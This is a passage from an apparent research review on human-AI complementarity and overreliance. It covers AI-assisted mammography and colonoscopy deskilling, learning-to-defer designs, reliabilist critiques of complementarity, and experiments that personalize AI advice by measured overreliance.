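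The AI also advised the radiologists. They saw the score for every examination. For scores of 8 and above, they also saw marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without the marks. The system flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The design therefore combined routing with recommendation-first assistance.

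Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the full results for about 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with two radiologists and no AI. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, so the AI group had a higher detection rate without a higher rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the difference was not statistically significant. Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings, 61,248 against 109,692, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

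Sending most mammograms to a single radiologist saved work, but it probably does not explain why more cancers were found. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader. The increase more likely came from the AI's scores and marks, though the trial did not test the parts of its design separately.

No group in the trial had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so the result cannot show complementarity. It does meet the lower standard, and against a tougher baseline than usual, because the comparison was with two radiologists. Retrospective studies give some idea of how the AI might have done alone. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI set to the same specificity as the first radiologist detected 68.3% of cancers, and the radiologist 68.6%. If the Swedish AI was about as good as one radiologist, the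 group whose radiologists used it probably did better than the AI would have alone. However, the Norwegian sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Lång and colleagues also cite the ethical and legal uncertainties of letting an AI read alone as a reason to keep a radiologist on every case, and say that leaving the final decision to radiologists satisfies existing requirements. A hospital that let the AI clear the 30,464 lowest-risk examinations alone would have saved much more work but missed the six cancers that radiologists found in them.

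Another option is to keep the AI's judgment separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI read every mammogram as an independent third reader and the radiologists could not see its results. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This is closer to statistical combination, because the AI could not influence the radiologists' first judgments.

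### When people receive only the leftovers

Routing rules usually rely on an estimate of how accurate people are on each kind of case. That estimate may become wrong once the AI handles the easy cases.

One worry is that people miss more targets in visual searches when targets make up a tenth or less of what they look at. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in simulated airport security and in real mammography. The Swedish design could have made the effect worse for single readers, who found about one cancer per 1,000 examinations, compared with about five per 1,000 in ordinary screening. Lång and colleagues tried to make use of the effect by showing radiologists the scores, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The trial gives no sign of net harm, since cancers between screening rounds did not become more common.

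Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found a different problem. They first showed that three common deferral methods can send people a very lopsided set of cases. In a task that involved classifying galaxies as smooth or not smooth, they made one type scarce in the training data. Its share of the images sent to people rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and to 67% with the third.

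They then asked 226 people to classify 150 such images without any help or feedback. The share of smooth galaxies was 50%, 90% or 10%, depending on the group. People recognized smooth galaxies 72% of the time when half the galaxies were smooth, but 62% of the time when 90% were. They were also worse at recognizing galaxies that were not smooth when those made up 90% of the images. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect.

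Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people distrusted long runs of the same answer, much as students do in a multiple-choice exam when the correct answer is "B" many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, the longer a run had lasted, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory. The participants had no warning that the mix might be uneven, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest that telling people could help.

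A drop of that size could cancel most of the benefit of routing. In the routing example, the person gets 20 of the 30 leftover cases right. If their accuracy fell by ten percentage points, they would get 17 right, and the total number of correct answers would fall from 84 to 81, one more than the AI gets right alone.

People do not always do worse when they receive the cases an AI leaves to them. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and others in which people who received cases an AI had deferred felt more capable and more satisfied than people who received random ones. They also cite Bondi and others (2022), who found that showing people the AI's prediction on a deferred case anchored their judgment. This finding favors sending the case without the prediction.

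People also get tired, and may tire faster if they get only hard cases. According to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), earlier methods assume that a person's accuracy stays constant. Its own method models accuracy as rising while the person warms up and falling as the workload builds. Each case sent to the person affects how well they will do on later ones, so the method has to plan the whole sequence. It may assign the AI a case that the person would probably get right, so that they are fresher for one where their help matters more.

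## The view that beating both is the wrong goal

Better designs, adaptive help and routing are all meant to achieve complementarity. Some critics doubt that it is worth pursuing, and their reasons differ enough to need separate answers.

### Less to gain from a stronger AI

Return to the first section's 100 cases, where the person scores 70 and the AI 80, and only the person is right in 10. Suppose a new version of the AI gets eight of those ten right and otherwise performs as before:

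| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 68 | 2 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

The AI now scores 88. Someone who always chose the better of the two answers would still score 90, but their gain over the AI would fall from 10 points to 2.

Ordinary people would find it much harder to beat the new AI. The team now does so only when 2r > 20(1 − q). Someone who never gives up a right answer has to accept more than 90% of the AI's corrections, up from just over half with the old AI. Among the seven clinical teams that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, the highest acceptance rate was 81%, in the spinal X-ray study. With that team's q and r (0.81 and 0.90), a person would score 85.2 with the old AI and 86 with the new one. The decisions get slightly better, but the team goes from 5.2 points above the old AI to 2 points below the new one.

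Ferrario and colleagues discuss the extreme case of a perfect AI. No team can achieve complementarity with such an AI, although a person who always defers to it will make no mistakes.

In medical diagnosis, AI alone already far outperforms physicians on some tests. Microsoft published one such result in *Science* in October 2026 for MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

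The study did not test physicians working with the AI, so it has no score for the two together. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study compared the AI with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and that simulated cases cannot show whether patients would do better.

The scores allow a rough estimate of how much a team could gain. If the physician's and the AI's errors were independent, only the physician would be right in about 6% of the very hard cases, and only the AI in about 53%. Even a physician who never gave up a right answer would have to accept more than 88% of the AI's corrections to beat the AI. On the emergency cases, the figures are 9% and 42%, and the physician would have to accept about 78%. If the same cases tend to be hard for both, the team could gain even less.

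Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients interact with the AI and researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This comparison could show how often the physician is right and the AI is wrong, but not how well the two work together.

The AI's lead extends beyond simulated patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study, also in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. Some cases came from a Boston hospital's emergency department, and researchers graded the diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, machine-learning researcher Gustavo Carneiro cautioned that the emergency task was to list possible diagnoses as a second opinion, not to make decisions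 in real time or manage patients.

One reply to the argument from stronger AI is that people may still be better at some kinds of case, even when AI is better on average. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking project, the AI was much more accurate than people overall, but a majority vote of people beat it on the sentences where it was least confident. AI can also be weak at one step of a job. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* covers an evaluation of 21 language models on 29 standardized cases. All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but did poorly at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. This supports the reply less strongly than the fact-checking result does, because it does not show that doctors would do better. The researchers also tested the models during 2025, and newer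 ones have since replaced them.

The reply holds only while such cases exist and a system can find them. With the new AI in the example, the person can improve on the AI in only two cases. A system that sends both to the person still does better than the AI alone if it also sends one case that only the AI would have got right, but sending two such cases cancels the gain.

Another reply is that people may have to stay in charge for reasons other than accuracy. The Swedish mammography trial left the final decision to radiologists partly because of legal and ethical uncertainty about letting an AI read mammograms alone. If the AI cannot lawfully decide, it makes little sense to reject a human-AI team for being less accurate than the AI. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping people in charge. In the ECG study that Campagner and colleagues reanalyzed,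 four fewer readings in every hundred were correct with clinicians in charge than with the AI deciding alone. A hospital may accept that loss, but it should know how large it is. The growing strength of AI is therefore a good reason not to require complementarity everywhere, but it should still be measured.

### What a past score can justify

Ferrario and colleagues object to complementarity on philosophical grounds. Researchers can calculate a complementarity score only once they know the right answers, so it cannot help a doctor who disagrees with an AI about today's scan decide which of them is right. The score may also go out of date when developers update the AI, the mix of patients changes or the doctors learn. It takes more work to collect than ordinary accuracy because someone has to record the person's answer and the AI's as well as the final decision.

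They also object to what the score leaves out. It measures only relative performance, so a person who is right 20% of the time and an AI that is right 25% of the time achieve complementarity if they reach 30% together, though nobody should rely on them. It is an average, so it can hide harm to a minority. A team that beats the AI by five percentage points for 90% of patients and trails it by ten for the other 10% is still 3.5 points ahead overall. It records only whether the team beat both, so a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, however much time the team spent. Finally, Ferrario and colleagues think complementarity lacks a proper theory. They find Hemmer and colleagues' account of differences in information and ability too general to explain how a person and an AI reconcile their answers.

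Their proposal builds on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads the temperature from a good thermometer is justified in believing it, even without knowing how thermometers work. Durán had already extended the idea to computer simulations and AI. Ferrario and colleagues apply it to the person, the AI and the way they work together, treating all three as a single process. A patient, manager or judge is justified in accepting the team's answer if this process is reliable for the task.

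Past complementarity is then evidence of reliability. It counts for more when the gain is large, lasts over time and does not overburden the people involved. Other evidence includes how accurate the team is for different groups of patients, whether anyone has tested it under the conditions in which it will be used, and whether the institution trains its staff, monitors errors and makes clear who is responsible. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability, since a team that defers to a perfect AI is reliable without it, and the team with 30% accuracy has it but is unreliable.

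Two of the paper's examples show how reliability differs from complementarity. Jack, a mathematics student, uses a free chatbot that makes plausible mistakes. He catches many of them by checking its work against textbooks, and it sometimes catches his. A classmate who copies the result has some reason to trust it because Jack and the chatbot have done well together before, but the reason is weak because nobody has properly tested the chatbot on this kind of mathematics. Clarice, a forensic examiner, compares voice recordings with validated software. She and the software are both accurate and usually agree, so working together adds little, and she has to document every extra check to a standard that will survive cross-examination. Her laboratory can be highly reliable with almost no complementarity.

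The proposal deals well with the complaint that complementarity is relative and ignores everything but accuracy, because low overall accuracy or harm to a minority now counts directly against a team. However, Ferrario and colleagues give no general weights for the different kinds of evidence, since they say the weights depend on the setting. Two hospitals could look at the same record and disagree about whether the process is reliable enough.

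A good record only partly answers the complaint about timing. It gives the patient a reason to accept the team's answers in general, but it does not help the doctor who disagrees with the AI about one scan. It is also unclear which record should count, which philosophers call the generality problem. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking AI was far less accurate on the sentences it was least confident about than on the full set. A verdict on one of those sentences belongs to both groups, so the process looks reliable when judged by the full set but doubtful when judged by the smaller group. The smaller group is the better guide here, but using it means measuring accuracy separately for different kinds of case, which routing and adaptive assistance already require.

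Ferrario and colleagues say that the evidence for a team's reliability weakens if updates or learning make its performance unstable. This is sensible, but it means someone has to keep collecting correct answers and remeasuring performance. In Jain and colleagues' project, the best design in one wave had no measurable benefit in the next.

The proposal mostly leaves the complaint about theory unanswered, because it explains why a record of complementarity matters but not when complementarity will occur. Ferrario and colleagues chose not to look for a single mechanism, and instead ask researchers to find out what makes teams reliable in each field. The conditions on q and r are more useful than this proposal to a designer choosing between two screens.

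For the size and cost of the gain, they offer a formula:

net gain = Δ − λc

Here Δ is how many fewer errors the team makes than the better of the person and the AI, c is the cost of working together, and λ is the number of avoided errors the institution demands per unit of cost. The team from the first section scored 81, one more than the AI. If working together takes 100 extra minutes and the institution demands one avoided error for every 50 minutes, then λ is 0.02 and the net gain is 1 − 2 = −1. The team achieves complementarity, but the improvement isn't worth the extra time. A team that scored 85.2 in the same time would have a net gain of 3.2.

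The result depends heavily on λ. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that high-risk institutions such as hospitals might set it high, because staff time is expensive there. But avoiding an error is also worth more in a hospital, which is a reason to set it low. They ask institutions to report and justify the value they choose, so others can at least see the judgment behind it.

They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because developers would then optimize for a yes-or-no score and could neglect everything else that makes a team reliable. In Clarice's laboratory, for example, such a rule would push her to spend scarce hours on gains that hardly matter. But a regulator who follows this advice still needs to know how accurate the team, the person alone and the AI alone are, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person's involvement is helping.

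### What accuracy now can cost later

Colonoscopy provides the best direct evidence that routine AI use can weaken people's own performance. During the procedure, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

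Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The Hospitalist.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
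| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI arrived.

The study was not randomized, and a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists other possible explanations for the decline: a trend over time, the season, or a change in the mix of patients. The patient mix is a particular worry because the "after" group contains only patients whose doctors did not use the AI. If doctors tended to turn it on for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have fewer to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The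 use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

The drop was larger in centers that started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance could explain some of this pattern, because a center with an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three. It would not explain why the average fell across all four centers.

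Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. Three months is a short time to lose that skill after thousands of procedures. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI's marks. The difference matters because a reminder or a few weeks without AI might restore attention but not a lost skill. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

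Other evidence is limited and mixed. The review found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in this study. Another group of colonoscopy researchers has since reported steady detection and no sign of skill loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those with conventional training. Beginners may learn what an adenoma looks like from the AI's marks, while experts have less to learn and more skill to lose. But the study covered only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result.

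An expert quoted by Science Media Centre (2025) said that if doctors detect less without AI, one could say "who cares if more cancer is identified", but that a biased, unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. Whether more cancer is identified depends partly on how often doctors use the AI. Suppose the AI raises detection by six points when doctors use it, but doctors who are used to it detect six points less without it. A clinic then finds more adenomas overall only if it uses the AI in more than half of its colonoscopies. If the AI adds only two points and the loss without it is still six, the clinic has to use it in more than three quarters.

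Skill loss can also distort measurements of complementarity. If researchers test people without the AI after months of using it, their scores may already have fallen, making them easier for a human-AI team to beat. In the Polish centers, a team that found adenomas in 25% of patients would have beaten the same doctors' unaided rate after the AI arrived, but not their rate before it. A fair comparison needs scores from before people started using the AI, or from similar people who never used it.

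Complementarity is still no worse a goal than beating the unassisted person, since help that meets only that lower standard could erode skill just as much. The risk of losing skill is a reason to judge assistance over months instead of by a single session, and to keep testing people without it. Preventing the loss may be harder than detecting it, since even the policies that Buçinca and colleagues trained to improve learning did not clearly teach people more than fixed assistance did.

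Responsibility raises a different problem, because the person who makes the final decision usually answers for it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong would then have a legal reason to follow it anyway. This pressure would raise q and lower r without helping doctors tell good advice from bad. If it led them to follow the AI every time, the team would be as accurate as the AI alone, and the doctors would still answer for its mistakes.

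## Whether people differ in stable ways that can be measured

Adapting help to the person is worthwhile only if people differ in lasting ways that a system can detect early. The differences also have to affect which form of help is best.

### Prescribing for aliens

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to act as doctors for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, and people had to work out which medicine the rules supported. One alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and had a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with thirst, bloating and a migraine called for tranquilizers. Tranquilizers were the best medicine because they used four of the five symptoms, while vitamins were also valid but used only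 three. People scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for a valid but inferior one, and 0 for any other.

The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. The four conditions were no AI, recommendation first, recommendation after, and one of these three chosen at random for each question.

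In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on the screen in every other shift. Once people had worked against the clock, they kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, which blurred the comparison. In the second experiment, 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or with none. These are the second experiment's results:

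| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Flawed advice followed, no timers | Flawed advice followed, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Recommendation first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Recommendation after | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 73% | 73% | 50% | 44% |

The three forms of help did not differ significantly in accuracy, with or without timers. (In the first experiment, the mix did worse than the other two under time pressure.)

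Swaroop and colleagues then split the people who had help at the median of overreliance, measured as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that a person adopted. The half who overrelied less achieved complementarity with every form of help, with and without timers, while the other half, the "overreliers", did not achieve it with any. With timers, the overreliers beat unassisted people but not the AI. Without timers, they did not do significantly better than unassisted people with any form of help.

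This result alone is no reason to personalize, because changing the form of help did not change which half succeeded. The people who had the random mix and timers provide a better reason. On hard questions, overreliers scored 55% with recommendation first and 70% with recommendation after, but recommendation after slowed them down. The others scored about the same with both and were faster with recommendation first. A system that could identify overreliers could therefore slow down only them, and only on hard questions. However, this analysis was exploratory and rests on about 23 overreliers, who each answered roughly four hard questions with each form of help.

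### How much the split builds in

Someone who adopts a wrong recommendation gives a wrong answer, so sorting people by overreliance partly sorts them by score. The half with the better scores will then look better against any baseline.

Luck alone could produce a large gap in scores. Without timers, people had time for about 16 questions, and about six of these would have come with flawed advice. Suppose that everyone is identical, adopts flawed advice half the time and otherwise finds the best medicine. By chance, some people will adopt it once and others five times. If we split people at the median number of flawed recommendations adopted, the lower half will have adopted about two of the six and the upper half about four. The average scores of the two halves will differ by about nine percentage points.

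To check that luck did not explain the pattern, Swaroop and colleagues classified people by the first half of the session and scored them on the second. Someone who was lucky in the first half is no more likely than anyone else to be lucky in the second. The pattern mostly held. The less reliant people still achieved complementarity in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, recommendation first without timers, their advantage over unassisted people narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The overreliers again never achieved complementarity.

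People also tended to stay in the same group. The paper doesn't report percentages, but if the groups were about equal in size, its test statistics imply that roughly 69% of people stayed in the same group without timers and 67% with them, compared with 50% by chance. The difference between people lasts for at least 20 minutes, but a system that classified everyone halfway through would be wrong about nearly a third of them afterwards. And in the first experiment, when people's first shift had no timers, their overreliance in it did not predict their group in the later shifts, some of which had timers.

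The check removes luck, but it cannot separate overreliance from skill or effort. Someone who finds the puzzles hard, or is not trying, is likely to adopt bad advice and score badly in both halves of the task. The unassisted people had no advice to follow, so researchers could not divide them by reliance and had to compare each assisted group with unassisted people in general. If the less reliant group is better at puzzles, that baseline is too low for them. People who would have scored 80% alone and also score 80% with help have not achieved complementarity, even though they beat both the AI's 70% and the average unassisted person's 66%. To settle this, researchers would have to test the same people with and without help.

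A median split also makes two groups out of any spread, just as it would divide a class into tall and short students. Swaroop and colleagues had some reason to expect two types, because many people in their pilot studies said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. But the split would look much the same if most people were somewhere in between.

Riedl and Weidmann treat the difference as a matter of degree. Their model of Bansal and colleagues' data gives each person a score for judgment and one for deference, adding the second when the AI is right and subtracting it when the AI is wrong:

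log-odds of a right answer = question's easiness + judgment ± deference

People's deference varied about half as much as their judgment did on book reviews, and nearly as much on beer reviews and logic questions. If one person has a 50% chance of answering a logic question correctly when the AI is wrong and an 80% chance when it is right, someone one standard deviation more deferential would have chances of about 33% and 89%. The model assumes a bell-shaped spread, so it cannot rule out that people fall into two types either. If the spread is bell-shaped, though, many people are close to the median, and a system with only two settings would treat people who are nearly the same in opposite ways.

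### Two questions with bad advice

Measuring overreliance directly requires knowing when the AI was wrong, which is usually unknown in a working system. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to address this with probe questions, which had known answers and on which the AI was designed to recommend a wrong answer. In their first study, 147 people treated fictional aliens under time pressure. During the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a probe, starting with the third.

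After two probes, which took about six minutes, the researchers could tell with 92% accuracy which half of the group a person belonged to. Adding response time, how often the person agreed with the AI, and personality scores did not improve the accuracy. Easy probes worked better than hard ones. Swaroop and colleagues had predicted this because most people are tempted to follow the AI on a hard question, while only overreliers would follow bad advice on an easy one.

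The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because the probes are part of the behavior they were used to predict. The paper's introduction describes the figure as predicting what people did on later questions, but the analysis defines overreliers by their behavior over the first ten minutes, which include the probes. At the pace people were working, they would have seen flawed advice perhaps five times in those ten minutes, including the two probes. Even if everyone were identical and adopted flawed advice half the time, a person's responses on the first two occasions would predict what they did on most of the five about 69% of the time. The 92% is well above that, so the probes did detect a difference between people. However, it appears to be the result for the best of four types of probe, which only about 37 people saw.

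An adaptive system needs to know what a person will do next. In the earlier experiments, about two thirds of people stayed in the same group from one half of a session to the other. If that rate holds, and the probes' errors are unrelated to whether people later switch groups, two probes would correctly identify a person's group in the second half only about 65% of the time.

The probes may also have partly measured how hard people were trying. Overreliers reported less effort, less pressure and less choice about doing the task, all of which could easily change from day to day in paid online work.

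Probes would be harder to use at work than in a game. They need realistic cases with known answers, and deliberately giving bad advice about a real patient could do harm. Airport baggage screening already uses similar tests, but Swaroop and colleagues point out that a doctor would know if a patient was fake.

### What personality questionnaires can predict

A questionnaire would avoid these problems, because people could fill it in before their first case. Swaroop and colleagues gave short personality questionnaires to three samples, the last of them from a later trial that used probes to personalize help. The table compares overreliers with everyone else:

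| Trait | Second alien experiment | Probe study (147 people) | Later trial (526 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Lower, not significant (p = .10 without timers) | Lower (p = .038) | Lower, not significant (p = .13) |
| Openness | No significant link | Lower (p = .020) | No significant link |
| Agreeableness | No significant link | No significant link | Higher (p = .022) |
| Neuroticism | Lower, not significant (p = .07 without timers) | No significant link | Significant (p < .001), direction unclear |
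| Actively open-minded thinking | Not measured | Not measured | Lower (p < .001) |

(For neuroticism in the later trial, the paper's text and statistics have overreliers scoring lower, but the heading above them has overreliers scoring higher.)

No trait had a significant link in more than one sample. Some of the significant links could be due to chance, since six independent tests of traits that make no difference would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The link for need for cognition, however, was in the same direction in all three samples. This matters for Buçinca and colleagues' learned policies, which used need for cognition to select the help people received.

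Actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider opinions other than one's own, is the most promising trait, but it was measured in only one sample. A highly significant correlation can also be too weak to sort people usefully. Among 526 people, a correlation of 0.15 would be significant at p < .001, but splitting people at the questionnaire's median score would put only about 55% of them in the correct half for the outcome it is meant to predict.

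Other research is just as divided. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several studies in which people high in need for cognition followed wrong recommendations less often. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) links reliance on AI to how people usually make decisions, such as whether they tend to leave them to others. By contrast, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that attitudes toward AI influenced how often people asked for advice, but that attitudes, usage habits and demographics had little relation to whether people relied on it.

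The tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that their puzzles were enough like a game to engage even people who usually dislike effortful thinking. They also measured need for cognition with only four questions, so the scores are noisy. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between reliance and a general tendency to trust. It proposes asking people after each decision how much they trust the AI, and using the answer to predict what they will do on the next one. This would not require people to differ in lasting ways, because it would measure a passing state.

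### Skill at the task

Skill may be a better basis for adaptation than personality. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research. They watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. The players judged 20 practice clips and 40 test clips alone, then 40 practice clips and 40 test clips with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Inkpen and colleagues grouped them by their unaided test scores:

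| Group | People | Practice alone | Test alone | Test with AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 53% | 51% | 67% | 64% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 68% | 74% | 40% |
| High | 9 | 83% | 88% | 88% | 20% |

The low group met the lower standard but stayed well below the AI, and the middle group roughly caught up with the AI. The high group gained nothing, so it didn't meet even the lower standard. Grouping people by a test score can create false gains, because people who were unlucky on the test will tend to do better next time. The practice round offers some reassurance here, since the low group did about as badly in it as on the test.

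Much of the difference between skill groups in the last column may come from skill alone, rather than from less skilled people relying too much on the AI. The column uses the broad count of overreliance, which includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI. If players were as accurate on the clips where the AI was wrong as on the rest, the low group would have matched wrong advice 49% of the time without any influence from the AI, the middle group 32% and the high group 12%. The AI's influence would then be about 15 percentage points for the low group and eight for each of the others.

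The weakest players agreed with the AI 74% of the time and the strongest 73%, so agreement rates alone would not have distinguished them. The strongest players accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, but a system can measure that difference only if it has the correct answers.

Inkpen and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake the AI made. One version caught 95% of stalls but recognized only 55% of flowing vessels, another did the reverse, and a third was right 75% of the time on both. With the version that caught most stalls, the middle group improved from 70% to 80% and outperformed the AI. With the other two, the group gained about four points, which was not significant. Players working alone were worse at spotting stalls than flowing vessels, so the version that caught most stalls made up for their weakness, and they could reject many of its false alarms.

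Only eight people in the middle group used that version, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The finding also may not support personalization. The middle and high groups shared the same weakness, and the low and high groups did not do significantly worse with that version than with the others, so a designer could reasonably give it to everyone.

It is harder to tell whether the AI helps an individual than whether it helps a group, because 40 clips are too few to measure one player's accuracy precisely. In the middle group, 11 of the 33 players scored lower with the AI than alone. If every player's true accuracy had risen from 68% to 74%, about eight of the 33 would still have scored lower by chance. A system that stopped helping the 11 players who scored lower would probably take useful advice away from many of them.

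A person's unaided score also only partly predicts how well they work with an AI. In Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset, in which people conversed with a language model, the correlation between ability alone and ability with the AI was 0.34. It was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which gives a more precise measure. Most people answered only three, so Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individual users.

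### Beyond a single session

These experiments measured people in a single session, but an employer would want to know whether a classification still holds weeks later. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024) tested 39 people on the same task twice, two weeks apart. In each of 153 rounds, people bet on one of two colors after seeing a chart of the odds and a recorded tip from a human adviser, who was helpful at some times and misleading at others.

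Karvelis and colleagues measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score both times and near 0 if the first score doesn't predict the second. It was 0.61 for accuracy but below 0.5 for how often people took the advice. They suspect that mood, motivation and energy explain much of the change, though they did not measure these. Their sample was small, and reliance on an AI may be steadier than trust in a person whose honesty keeps changing. Still, the comparison suggests that skill may be a more stable basis for adapting assistance than willingness to follow advice.

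Swaroop and colleagues doubt that overreliance is a stable trait, and expect that a system would have to measure it again for each new task. Overreliance also depends on how the AI helps. Without timers, people followed flawed advice more often when the AI's recommendation came first on only some questions than when it came first on all of them. In the later trial, the help people received early on affected how they used the AI for the rest of the session. Changing someone's help in response to their measured overreliance may therefore make that measurement out of date.

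## Whether adapting to the person helps beyond knowing when the AI is wrong

An adaptive system can use information about how likely the AI is to be wrong on the current case and about how the person tends to respond to advice. If the first kind of information produced all the gains, one rule could serve everyone, and nobody would have to answer probe questions or let an employer track their mistakes. The best-known trials used both kinds at once, so we cannot tell from their success which one mattered.

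### The 2025 personalization trial

Swaroop and colleagues developed their probe questions for a trial in which 526 people treated sick aliens during a timed 20-minute shift. As in the earlier alien experiments, a fifth of the simulated AI's recommendations were wrong and another fifth were valid but inferior. Everyone started with a random mix of no advice, a recommendation before making their own decision, and a recommendation after it. After two probes, about six minutes in, the system classed each person as an overrelier or not and changed the help it gave.

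The researchers had prepared a policy for each group:

| AI's recommendation | Question | Overreliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best or inferior | Easy | Recommendation first | Recommendation after |
| Best or inferior | Hard | Recommendation first | Recommendation first |
| Wrong | Easy | No advice | Recommendation first |
| Wrong | Hard | No advice | Recommendation first |

They built these policies from the answers people gave in an earlier experiment, where they received a random mix of forms of help. For each combination of group, recommendation and difficulty, they picked the form of help with significantly better scores, or the quicker one if scores were similar. If the choice was still unclear, they simulated candidate policies by drawing from the recorded answers and kept the one that scored highest. The policy for overreliers hides wrong recommendations, while the other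 policy shows them because careful people can check a wrong answer quickly and may solve part of the puzzle by doing so.

After the probes, some people got their own group's policy and some got the other group's. Others saw the recommendation first on every question, or continued with the random mix. The scores below are percentage points above or below the AI's own score:

| Help after the probes | Overreliers | Everyone else | All | Seconds per question, overreliers | Seconds per question, everyone else |
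|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group's policy | +3 | +5 | +4 | 32.5 | 50.6 |
| Other group's policy | -3 | +8 | +3 | 37.5 | 39.8 |
| Recommendation first | -3 | +9 | +4 | 31.0 | 43.5 |
| Random mix | -10 | +9 | 0 | 39.1 | 48.6 |

Across all participants, personalizing did not significantly improve accuracy (p = .11). Overreliers did score higher with their own policy than with any of the alternatives (p = .006 or lower for each). For everyone else, accuracy did not differ significantly between the policies, though they scored lowest with the personalized one. They also took significantly longer per question with it, by 11 seconds compared with the other group's policy and 7 seconds compared with recommendation first.

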